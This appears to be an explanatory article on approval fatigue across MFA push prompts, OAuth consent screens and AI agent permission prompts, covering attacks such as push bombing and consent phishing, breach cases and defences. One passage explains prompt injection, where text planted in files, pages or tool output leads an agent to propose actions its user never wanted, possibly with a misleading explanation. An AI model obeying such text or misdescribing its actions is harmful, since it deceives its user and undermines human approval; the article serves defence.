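# How attackers exploit approval fatigue in logins, app permissions and AI agent prompts, and how to defend against it

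## What approval steps are for and why people stop reading them

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they get too many approval prompts. An approval prompt is a message that a person must accept before a login, a grant of access or another action can go ahead. Attackers exploit this fatigue by sending prompts until the person gives in, or by making a harmful request look like the harmless ones the person accepts every day.

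Systems leave these decisions to people because people often know something the software cannot find out. A login server can check that a password is correct, but it cannot see who typed it. Browser security warnings follow the same reasoning. According to *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a browser that is certain of an attack blocks the page, and it lets the user choose only when the alarm may be false.

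Some decisions also have no single right answer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets software send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for someone booking through a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

### Three everyday prompts

A woman types her password to open her work email on a new laptop. Her phone shows the prompt "Is this you signing in?", she taps "Yes", and the inbox opens. This is a form of multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that requires at least two kinds of evidence of identity, here a password and possession of a phone. The prompt lets her refuse the login if someone else has typed her password.

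A man signs up for a scheduling app. The app sends him to his email provider's website, where a screen shows that the app is requesting permission to read his mail and see his calendar. These permissions are the app's scope. If he clicks "Allow", the provider gives the app a token, a digital credential that lets it use his account without the password. He may never see that screen again, but the app can keep its access for months.

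An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, calling tools or operating a browser. The approval prompt that its software shows before it acts is called a permission prompt. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads a few files, and then a permission prompt appears for a command it is about to run. The programmer presses a key to approve it, and half a minute later another prompt appears.

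Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long prompted users by default before each command or file change. Anthropic admits in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that, as a result, "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving." The company has since moved its individual and team plans to an automated check (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Frequent prompting is still common, though. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, four relied on it at least some of the time.

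The three prompts differ in how often they appear and how much harm a wrong answer can do. Login prompts may arrive a few times a day, and one mistaken "Yes" can open a whole account. Consent screens are rare for most people, but the access they grant lasts. A busy developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts from AI agents a day, mostly for trivial actions but occasionally for one that can't be undone.

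### What an approval step takes for granted

An approval prompt protects people only if they read it, it accurately describes what will happen, they can tell a good request from a bad one, and refusing is easy.

Research on warnings, from medicine labels to software, uses a similar chain of steps. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study of phone apps by Felt, Ha and colleagues, adopts a version in which a person must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, care about it and then act on it. A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant, so even a perfectly worded request is useless to someone who does not look at it.

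Push bombing undermines approval steps, which rely on refusal being easy. An attacker with a stolen password tries to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a prompt to the account owner's phone. The owner may read every prompt and know that the login isn't theirs, but another prompt follows each refusal, and accepting looks like the quickest way to make them stop.

In consent phishing, the attacker tricks a person into granting the attacker's app access to an account on the provider's genuine consent screen. The screen may accurately describe what the app will do, such as read mail. But the person can't be relied on to tell a good request from a bad one, because that depends on who is behind the app and what they intend. People have trouble even telling who is showing them a prompt. Harbach and Johnson (2026), in *Who am I Talking to?*, added a "Security & Privacy" brand cue to Android's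 permission prompts and found that it did not help people identify where the prompts came from. They call reliance on users to pick out trusted screens "a fragile security paradigm".

Attacks on AI agents can break the assumption that a permission prompt is accurate. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the agent treats that text as instructions. This is possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". The agent may then propose an action that its user never wanted, in a permission prompt that has the usual format and appears during a task the user did set. If the agent also wrote the explanation beside the command, that explanation may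 be wrong. Even if the prompt shows the exact command, the user still has to understand it.

An approval step depends on people reading the request. Ordinary use leads them to stop reading before any attacker is involved, and this makes every attack on the step easier.

### Wearing a person down, or blending in

In push bombing, the attacker wears a person down by sending many requests. Consent phishing and attacks through an AI agent's permission prompts usually need only one request, disguised as part of a routine the person already follows. The legitimate system created that routine through weeks of harmless prompts. Claude Code users, for instance, approve 97% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count, so a harmful one would arrive in the middle of a long run of approvals.

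Thirty login prompts in ten minutes stand out in a log, and a server can cap them. The target also tends to notice that something is wrong and can report it. But a single disguised request leaves one approval that looks like all the others in the records, and the person who gave it has no reason to report anything, so caps and alarms do little to stop it. Defenders have to change the prompt itself, reduce the number of harmless prompts around it, or add a check that does not depend on the person.

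### What research on computer warnings has found

Much of the evidence on attention to prompts comes from studies of browser warnings and app permissions. The central idea is habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. On the standard account, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first sees it, then responds less to later stimuli that match. The response partly recovers after a break from the stimulus and returns when the stimulus changes.

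In 2011, every Android user who installed an app from Google's app store passed through a page listing what the app could do, which made it a good test of whether people read such requests. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, of whom 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people overstate their caution in surveys, the team also watched 25 users install apps on their own phones. Of the 24 who had installed an app before, four looked at the page, ten did not look but knew the list existed, and ten did not know it was there. Two of those last ten had mistaken the page for legal terms.

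Three of the people who knew about the list but ignored it volunteered that they had stopped reading it. At the time, about 90% of apps triggered a permission warning. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but she stopped caring because so many did.

Reading the permissions would not have been enough, because few people understood them. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew what it did. Still, a fifth of the people in the observed group could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

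Akhawe and Felt found a much larger attentive group among browser users. They studied 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during normal browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. Users clicked through to the page despite 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. For SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt use these numbers to reject the common picture of the "oblivious" user. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, while SSL warnings often came from a badly configured server rather than an attack.

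Chrome's SSL warnings also gave a view of repetition at work, since the same page could report different errors:

| Error in Chrome's SSL warning | Share of warnings | Users who clicked through | Time by which about half had clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from an untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate for a different site name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
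| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common error, an untrusted certificate, fastest and most often. Habituation predicts this, but the data can't prove that habituation was the cause. A site with an untrusted certificate shows the error on every visit, so regular visitors expect the warning and may be right to ignore it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked last week.

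Part of the gap in click-through rates between the browsers arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome nine in ten (90%). Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that if a person believes a warning is a false alarm, showing it again reduces their trust in the browser and adds no security.

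Adding an "Are you sure?" step may not stop more people from clicking past a warning. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required only one, yet Chrome's users got past more often. Of the Firefox users who had taken the first two of three steps past an SSL warning, 84% took the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click through the remaining steps.

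A group at Brigham Young University used brain scans to observe habituation directly. In an early single-session experiment, Anderson, Vance and others found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second viewing of a warning. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) followed 15 people over a working week. Each spent half an hour a day in the scanner, with an eye tracker running, and looked at 260 images, 160 of them security warnings. Some images were new each day so that the researchers could separate habituation from tiredness.

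Attention fell sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. The average number of points where participants' eyes rested dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss. Vance and colleagues conclude that the cause is "an obligatory neurobiological response, rather than willful carelessness". If so, telling staff to pay more attention will not help much. But the experiment differed from ordinary work, because people in the scanner had no app to install and nothing to lose, and they saw 160 warnings in half an hour, more than anyone sees at work.

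The same group therefore ran a field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). It comes closest to the situation of someone who approves requests all day. For three weeks, 102 students each installed and ranked three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The store listed each app's permissions before installation. The students were told to refuse any app with one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. They had passed a quiz on the four, and had been warned that they could lose their course credit if they approved too many dangerous apps.

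The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%. Participants still knew and cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. They weren't overwhelmed by prompts either, since they saw fewer than five a day.

The students had a daily task to finish, and installing a risky app never hurt them, so some of them may have learned that the rule didn't matter. Most people who face approval prompts are in the same position. But the experiment was easier than real life in one way, because more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, which gave the students constant practice in refusing. A person who approves logins or agent commands may go months without seeing a bad request.

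Bravo-Lillo and colleagues studied a situation much like the disguised request, in work summarised by Vance and colleagues. Participants clicked through the same dialog box in quick succession until its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds.

### What better design has achieved

How much people's attention to a warning declines depends partly on its design. In the field experiment, a second version of the store changed the warning's colours, layout or animation each time it appeared. Students in both groups began by refusing 87% of risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw the changing warning still refused 76%, compared with 55% for those who saw the fixed one. Variation therefore slowed habituation but did not stop it.

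Google got a larger effect by redesigning Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that tested the wording and the layout separately. With the old warning, 31% of users turned back. Simpler text in the old layout raised that to 32%, and the same text in a new layout raised it to 58%. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding behind a grey "Advanced" link. After Google released it to all users, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty does not explain the gain.

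The new warning steered users to safety, but they did not understand it much better than the old one. When asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking email, 49% picked the right answer out of two, about what guessing would produce. Three years later, *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) reported that redesigns had made more people heed warnings, but that many still did not understand them.

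This kind of steering is hard to apply to approval prompts. A browser can push everyone to turn back from a suspect page because people rarely lose much by doing so. But a login or permission prompt usually appears because the person wants the action to go ahead. A design that nudged them towards "No" would mostly obstruct legitimate work, and people would soon learn to work around it.

Asking less often is more promising. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to estimate how many warnings a new system would raise before building it. Browser makers have begun to apply the idea to permission requests too. According to Android Authority, Chrome 155 for Android replaces the prominent request to send notifications with a smaller one that people can ignore while they keep reading.

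The kind of request also seems to affect how carefully people read. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan may contain more to object to than a single command, so differences in attention may not explain the whole gap. But users who reject that many plans are evidently still reading some of what they are asked to approve.

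## Protecting login approvals from repeated push requests

### How a stolen password triggers the prompt

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that after a user enters a password, the identity platform (the service that checks logins for an organisation's systems) sends a signal to an app on the user's phone. The app then shows a prompt, which the user taps to approve the login.

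The platform sends a push request only after someone enters the correct password. An attacker who has the password can trigger these requests from any computer, without stealing or infecting the owner's phone or knowing its number. If the owner receives an unexpected request, someone else may know the password.

According to CISA, attackers get passwords from lists leaked from hacked websites and by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Criminals also buy passwords that malware has copied from people's computers.

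A basic prompt doesn't show which login it belongs to. If an attacker enters the owner's password just as the owner signs in, the owner gets two prompts and can't tell them apart.

### Push bombing and the fake help desk

In push bombing, also called MFA fatigue, an attacker can send hundreds of prompts to a phone in a short time, according to CISA. The owner may approve one by accident, because they think it is genuine, or because they want the prompts to stop.

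Lapsus$ was a loose extortion group that included several teenagers and broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks, examined these intrusions and similar ones in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The board found that attackers of this kind sometimes sent prompts late at night or at other inconvenient times, possibly to make people more likely to accept. In a few cases they also posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the prompts.

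Someone who gets an unexplained login prompt has a good reason to refuse it. But an attacker posing as the help desk can call or message with an innocent explanation and present approval as the way to fix the problem, so even an employee who reads every prompt may approve it.

Some attackers didn't try to persuade the account owner. The board describes criminals paying employees and contractors to hand over passwords or approve login requests. Others used a SIM swap, in which a mobile carrier moves the target's phone number to a SIM card the attacker holds, to receive login codes sent by text message or voice call. Better prompts don't stop either attack, because a bribed employee cooperates knowingly and an attacker who receives the codes doesn't need the owner's approval.

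### The Uber and Cisco breaches

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a push bombing attack on one of its contractors in September 2022. Malware had infected the contractor's personal device, and Uber thinks the attacker probably bought the stolen work password on the dark web. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

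The attacker used that account to reach several others and gained higher permissions in Slack, G-Suite and other tools. Uber's staff then saw a message from the attacker in a Slack channel for the whole company, and the attacker changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image. Uber said the attacker had downloaded some Slack messages and had accessed or downloaded information from an invoicing tool. The company said it had found no sign of access to the systems behind its apps or to the databases that held customers' card numbers and trip histories.

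Uber published this account within days, while still investigating. Uber did not mention a phone call or say how many requests were sent, so the case shows that repeated requests can succeed but not how many it took.

Cisco's breach a few months earlier involved more persuasion. According to Cisco Talos (2022), the company's security research unit, an attacker first took over an employee's personal Google account, to which Chrome had synced the employee's saved work credentials. The attacker then sent many push requests and phoned the employee. The employee reported several calls over several days from people claiming to represent support organisations the employee trusted. The employee eventually accepted a push, which let the attacker into Cisco's private network.

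After that one mistaken approval, the attacker enrolled a series of new devices for MFA and could then approve logins without the employee. Cisco's security team noticed when the attacker gained administrator privileges and began logging in to multiple systems. The attacker stole the contents of one employee's online folder, which Cisco said were not sensitive, and employee login data from the company's directory.

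Cisco reset every employee's password and removed the attacker, who spent the following weeks trying to get back in. The attacker mainly targeted people who might have changed only one character of their old password. A password reset stops push bombing only if the attacker can't guess the new password.

### How these groups work now

The Cyber Safety Review Board found no sign in 2023 that Lapsus$ was still active under that name, but could not rule out that members had joined other groups. The board also studied related groups, including 0ktapus. A slightly different spelling of that name is an alias of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks.

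*Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and CISA with partners in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, is the current official description of the group's methods. The July 2025 revision still lists push bombing, SIM swaps and calls from fake IT staff, and adds calls to the help desk from attackers posing as employees.

Attackers first find out what the help desk requires before it will reset a password. They then gather those details about a particular employee from further calls, social media and leaked databases. In the final call, they persuade the help desk to reset the password, move the employee's MFA to a device they control, or both. The employee never gets a prompt to refuse, because the new prompts go to the attackers.

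Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom* reports that device compromise, in which an attacker registers a device as a trusted means of login, rose 178% from 2024 to 2025. Talos attributes most of the rise to phone calls that trick administrators into registering the device. According to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*, administrators managed the registration in 77% of the device compromise cases in Talos' data, and users did so in 12%.

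### How often people accept a false request

In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. A request is "simple" if users can approve it without any information from the login screen, even if they have to enter a PIN. Weinert did not report how many users Microsoft studied or how it tested them, so the 1% is a rough guide.

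Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 real push attacks made between June 2023 and May 2024 on businesses that use Duo, Cisco's login product. Users accepted 5% of them. The true rate may be higher, because a false request that someone accepts can look like an ordinary login and go uncounted.

Most users who accepted a request had received between one and five, and very few had received 20 to 50. Most attacks may have been short, so these figures don't show that short attacks work better than long ones. Comparing the two would require knowing how many requests the people who refused had received.

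The timing suggests that attackers often try to blend in with ordinary logins. In the US data, false requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people sign in for the day. Requests within one attack usually came less than a minute apart, and they most often failed because nobody responded before they expired. Talos infers that attackers send each person a few requests at a busy hour and then move on to someone else. The contractor at Uber faced a more sustained attack than is typical in the Duo data.

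In the first quarter of 2024, users accepting false push requests was the underlying cause of 25% of the security incidents that Cisco Talos helped customers handle. These incidents were serious enough for customers to call in Cisco, so the figure does not measure how often people accept false requests. A rise in push attacks also does not necessarily mean that MFA is failing. In IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024), Nick Biasini of Talos says the rise reflects how widely organisations have adopted MFA, which forces attackers to deal with it.

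Cisco reports that about 30% of MFA spray attacks in 2025, which include unrequested push prompts, targeted the systems that control other logins, up from 24% in 2024. Someone who breaks into such a system may be able to change other people's access or the MFA rules. Technology companies received 36% of the attacks, and Help Net Security's summary links this to their standardised systems and predictable login patterns. These are shares without totals or acceptance rates, so they can't show whether people have become better at refusing unrequested prompts.

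### What repetition adds

Suppose that a person accepts each false request with probability p, and that each decision is independent of the others. The person refuses one request with probability 1-p and refuses all n of them with probability (1-p)^n. The probability of accepting at least one is therefore:

1-(1-p)^n

If each request has Microsoft's 1% chance of being approved, an attacker who sends 50 requests has about a 39% chance (1-0.99^50) of getting at least one approval, and the chance passes one half at 69 requests. An error rate that looks tolerable for one login becomes a serious weakness when an attacker can send unlimited requests.

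For five requests, the formula gives an acceptance rate of about 5%, which matches Cisco's rate. This is weak evidence for the formula because the two companies studied different people and Cisco did not publish the average number of requests per attack.

Requests are probably not independent, because some people are more likely to accept them than others. Suppose that 2% of people accept half of the requests they receive and everyone else always refuses. The first request still succeeds 1% of the time, but even 50 requests succeed with only 2% of people. Further requests also add nothing to the attacker's chances if the person recognises the attack at the first prompt, refuses the rest and reports it, or if the phone is in another room when they arrive.

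But repetition can also make each request more likely to succeed than the last, because people get tired of the notifications and a caller may be urging them to accept. If p starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every refusal, it is only 5.9% by the fiftieth request, but the chance that the person has accepted at least one request by then is 83%.

| Requests sent | Constant 1% chance | 2% of people accept half, the rest none | Chance rises by 0.1 points per refusal |
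|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% | 83% |

All three columns fit Microsoft's figure for the first request, so an organisation can't use that figure alone to predict how its staff will respond to a long attack.

The formula is more reliable when requests go to different people, whose decisions influence each other less. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request, and each has a 1% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1-0.99^100, or about 63%. To each employee, the single request doesn't look like a bombardment. Cisco's data shows a similar pattern, which limits the protection gained from counting requests to each account separately.

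### Limiting the number of requests

Limiting push requests reduces how many an attacker can send to a user. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the login rules for US government systems, recommends a "reasonable limit" on the rate or total number of push notifications since the last successful login. The recommendation is in the *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* chapter of SP 800-63B, revision 4, the authentication standard in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Many organisations outside the US government also follow NIST's rules. NIST doesn't require the limit, and it lets each organisation choose the number.

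The standard's general limit of 100 consecutive failed attempts would be far too high for simple approvals. NIST chose it partly with six-digit codes in mind, and 100 guesses at such a code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If a person accepts 1% of requests, an attacker who sends 100 would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approval, by the formula above.

A limit of five prompts, for example, would stop an attack like the one Uber described, provided the contractor refused the first five. It would do much less against the attacks in Cisco's data, where most people who accepted had received five or fewer. Attackers can also stay under the limit by moving from one account to the next. An organisation therefore needs to look for failed approvals across all its accounts as well as limit the prompts sent to each one.

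The main drawback of a strict limit is that an attacker can use it up and lock the owner out. NIST recognises this risk and allows organisations to take additional steps to reduce it. Even so, strict limits seem to deter attackers. Talos describes universities as a very unfavourable target for MFA spray attacks in 2025, partly because most enforce lockouts and limits on login attempts.

When a login looks suspicious, Microsoft's Authenticator app sends no notification, and the user sees the request only after opening the app. Someone who is trying to log in will open it to find the request, while the target of an attack isn't disturbed. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* quotes Weinert as saying that this had prevented more than 6 million notifications, the vast majority of them triggered by hackers. The rest presumably came from real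 users with unusual logins, who had to open the app themselves.

Replacing the stolen password goes further, because it stops the attacker from sending prompts. Microsoft's system can raise an account's risk rating when someone enters the correct password from an unfamiliar place and then fails to get approval. Organisations with the right licence can set it to require a new password at the user's next sign-in. The attacker may be able to keep sending prompts until then, and the user has to choose a new password even if the alarm was false.

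CISA also asks organisations to train people to report login requests they don't recognise, and to investigate any request that a user denies. A denied request may be the first evidence of a stolen password. Investigations take staff time, though, and someone who presses the wrong button during an ordinary login creates the same record.

### Showing the location and the app

Weinert also recommended that the prompt show which app the login is for and where it appears to come from. This helps people who are willing to read the prompt but can't otherwise tell whose login it is. If they don't recognize the app, or the login appears to come from another country, they have a reason to refuse.

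Attackers can make a login's location look ordinary. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that they used commercial virtual private networks, which route traffic through another computer, to appear close to their targets, and sometimes connected through home internet addresses. The attacker in Cisco's breach switched to home addresses after services that hide a user's location worked poorly. The app may look normal too, since attackers usually want the same email or network access that employees use every day.

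The added details create almost no extra work for users, but this is also a weakness because people can still approve without reading them. Based on habituation research, someone used to approving a login every morning may well overlook a new line of text. An attacker can also call the user and explain away a strange location. If genuine logins showed the wrong location, for instance because an employee connected through the company's private network, people would learn to ignore mismatches.

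### Number matching

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the person must type into their phone to approve the login. In a push bombing attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the account owner doesn't know what to type. They can't let the attacker in just by pressing a button out of habit, by accident, or to make the prompts stop. Each attempt has a new number, so sending more prompts gains the attacker very little.

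In an older design, the phone and the login screen both showed a code, and the person confirmed that they matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because people can approve without comparing the codes, and it cites "authentication fatigue" attacks as evidence. It also rejects designs that let the person pick the number from a short list. With three choices, a person who picks one just to stop the prompts has a one-in-three chance of letting the attacker in.

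Longer numbers are harder to guess. Weinert describes a two-digit number, which a random guess would match about once in 100 tries. NIST requires at least six digits, which cuts that to one in a million. Weinert's two digits and the four that Talos mentions for Duo both fall short of this standard. The difference is probably small in practice, since few people would keep guessing numbers for a login they hadn't started, but a short number leaves some risk if an organisation doesn't limit attempts.

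According to Weinert, number matching and the added login details "eliminated" MFA fatigue attacks in Microsoft's tests with live customers. Microsoft tested the two together and published no figures, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Number matching probably accounts for most of the effect, since it directly prevents users from approving a login with a careless tap. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft later made it compulsory for Authenticator push notifications.

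An attacker can still defeat number matching by calling the employee and reading out the number shown on the login screen, which the employee then types into the phone. Weinert acknowledges this and says users should not accept a number that reaches them this way, but the caller is posing as someone the employee trusts. The advisory on Scattered Spider reports that fake IT staff have persuaded employees to reveal one-time login codes, and typing in a number from a caller may feel less risky than giving one away. Number matching alone might therefore not have prevented the breach at Cisco, where callers tried for days to persuade the employee.

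An attacker can defeat number matching without calling the victim by setting up a fake login page that relays everything between the victim and the genuine site. When the victim enters a password, the genuine site produces a number, which the fake page displays. The victim types the number into their phone, believing the login is their own, and the attacker captures the session cookie, a token that keeps a browser logged in. Cisco Talos' *State of the art phishing MFA bypass* describes ready-made kits for this attack, such as Tycoon 2FA and Evilproxy, whose developers have made them easier to use and harder to detect.

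NIST explains that whenever a person copies a code by hand, nothing ties the code to the connection they are using, so an impostor can pass it on. CISA therefore recommends number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt a stronger method.

Number matching is cheap for an organisation that already uses push logins. Several major login products include it, and almost 10,000 organisations were using Microsoft's version daily by September 2022, before Microsoft made it compulsory. Users must look at two screens and type a number at each login, which is a little slower than tapping a button. The organisation must also turn off simpler methods, such as plain voice approval, because an attacker who can choose one of them can bypass number matching.

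### Phishing-resistant authentication

Phishing-resistant authentication replaces the person's judgement with a cryptographic check of the site. NIST defines it as a login method that keeps usable secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). The most common form uses the FIDO2 and WebAuthn standards, which passkeys and plug-in security keys are based on.

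When a person registers a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys for that site. The site receives the public key, and the person keeps the private key. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge. The browser checks which site it is connected to, and the device signs the challenge with the private key that belongs to that site's address. The site then checks the signature with the public key. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no matching key to use, even if the page fools the person.

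This also stops push bombing. A stolen password no longer triggers a notification on the owner's phone, because the signature has to come through the browser that is logging in. The FBI and CISA advise organisations to adopt these methods, or similar ones based on digital certificates, and state that neither push bombing nor SIM swaps work against them. An attacker also can't call the owner and read out a number to enter, because the login presents a challenge that only the owner's key can answer. Since the owner no longer gets an unexpected prompt as a warning, the organisation has to watch its login records for failed attempts.

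Smart cards such as those US federal employees carry tie the signature to the specific encrypted connection as well as the site. NIST considers this more secure than tying it to the site alone, because it still works if an attacker has fraudulently obtained a certificate in the genuine site's name. However, NIST accepts both approaches as phishing-resistant.

Attackers can still get around both. Talos has seen attackers steal the tokens of employees who had already logged in, which lets them skip the login. An attacker may also be able to choose an older login method that the account still allows. Passkeys copied between devices through a cloud service depend on the security of that service. NIST permits such copying at its middle assurance level but not at its highest. The Cisco breach began when a browser copied a work password to a personal account, which shows why an employer might want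 to control where employees' passkeys are copied.

Organisations still use push approvals mainly because phishing-resistant MFA is hard to adopt. Route Fifty's *Why you need phishing-resistant MFA* (2022) summarises the obstacles that CISA identified: some systems don't support it, staff need training, some users resist a change in how they log in, and the organisation needs "highly mature identity management practices". CISA suggests starting with the most valuable targets, such as email, remote access, system administrators, senior officials and human resources staff. That order fits the 2025 data, in which attackers concentrated on systems that control other logins.

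NIST's rules allow for a gradual change by requiring systems at its middle level only to offer a phishing-resistant option, while those at the highest level must require it. But an optional passkey protects only the people who choose it. Even then, an attacker may be able to log in with a push approval if the user still can.

### Account recovery through the help desk

People lose phones and security keys, so every organisation needs a way to restore access. If a help desk will register a new device for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, an attacker can get past even the best login method. Scattered Spider exploits this weakness by calling help desks.

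Help-desk workers also approve requests when they reset logins. They may handle many genuine requests for every false one, and they are under pressure to get colleagues back to work. Unlike a push prompt, a caller can answer questions and respond to the worker's doubts. Personal details are weak proof of identity because attackers collect them before they phone. Calling the employee back on their mobile number may not help either, because attackers sometimes take over that number first.

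Talos recommends strictly controlling who can enrol a new device and using phishing-resistant login. After its own breach, it also advised limiting enrolment and access from unmanaged or unknown devices, and telling employees how genuine support staff will contact them. A help desk could also require confirmation from the employee's manager or an in-person identity check before moving someone's MFA to a new device.

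These checks slow recovery for everyone who really has lost a phone, and they are hardest to apply where people and devices change often. Device compromise attacks targeted higher education more than any other sector in 2025. Talos suggests that the sector's many unmanaged devices, light checks on new devices and public staff directories contributed. Universities were poor targets for repeated push requests, but their strong login limits did not protect them from attackers who could register their own devices.

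## Controlling consent to third-party apps

An attacker who can't get past an organisation's login can ask an employee to connect an app instead. The app gets its own access to the account and keeps it after the employee logs out, so the attacker never has to log in as the employee.

### How an app gets access to an account

Apps connect to accounts through an industry standard called OAuth. When the man in the earlier example connects his scheduling app, it works like this:

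1. Before launch, the app's developer registers it with the email provider. The developer chooses the name that users will see and gives a web address to which the provider will send them back.
2. When the man clicks "Connect", the app sends his browser to the provider's website with a request that lists the scopes it wants, such as reading mail and seeing the calendar.
3. The provider signs him in, with a second factor if his employer requires one, and shows him the consent screen.
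4. When he accepts, the provider sends his browser back to the app's address with an authorization code.
5. The app exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents each time it fetches his mail or calendar.

An access token usually lasts about an hour. The provider can also issue a refresh token, which lets the app get new access tokens while the user is away, without asking for approval again. Microsoft sets the default lifetime of most refresh tokens at 90 days. An app gets a new refresh token each time it uses the old one, so an app that does this regularly can stay connected for much longer.

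Before OAuth, many apps asked people for their email password. OAuth is much safer, because an app with only a calendar scope can't read mail, and the user can disconnect it without changing their password.

### Where consent phishing enters

In consent phishing, the attacker is the app's developer. Microsoft has seen attackers register apps under names such as "Enable4Calc" and "SettingsEnabler", which could pass for office add-ins. In one campaign, attackers emailed people a request to review and sign a document, with a link to Microsoft's login page. After the victims signed in, they saw a genuine consent screen for granting the app access to their accounts.

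The login page in this attack is real, so training people to spot fake pages doesn't help. The web address is right, and the password goes only to the provider. A second factor doesn't stop the attack, because the victim completes it as part of a real login. Phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys also let the login through, because they check the site, which is genuine. These checks confirm that the right person has logged in to the right site, but not who owns the app.

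The victim has to judge the app by a name the attacker chose and a list of permissions that can be hard to follow. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026) reproduces the text that Microsoft shows for dozens of permissions, including three separate ones called "Read your mail", "Read mail you can access" and "Read user basic mail". Someone who has never managed SharePoint is unlikely to guess that "Read items in all site collections" covers documents on an organisation's SharePoint sites.

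In May 2017, a worm spread through Gmail using an app that its creator had named "Google Docs". Victims got an email, apparently from someone they knew, inviting them to open a shared document. The link led to Google's consent screen, where the app requested permission to manage their email and contacts. If they accepted, the app sent the same invitation to their contacts. Google said it stopped the campaign within about an hour and that fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users were affected. Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could have been a million people.

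In December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, received an email that seemed to come from the Chrome Web Store and warned that the company's browser extension broke the store's rules. The link led to a genuine Google consent screen for an app called "Privacy Policy Extension", and the employee accepted. That single approval let the attacker publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users. The malicious version stayed in the store for about a day. According to Cyberhaven, the employee had MFA and Advanced Protection, Google's strictest account security, but never got an MFA prompt. The attacker used the permission to publish extensions, so a rule that protected only mail and files would not have stopped the attack.

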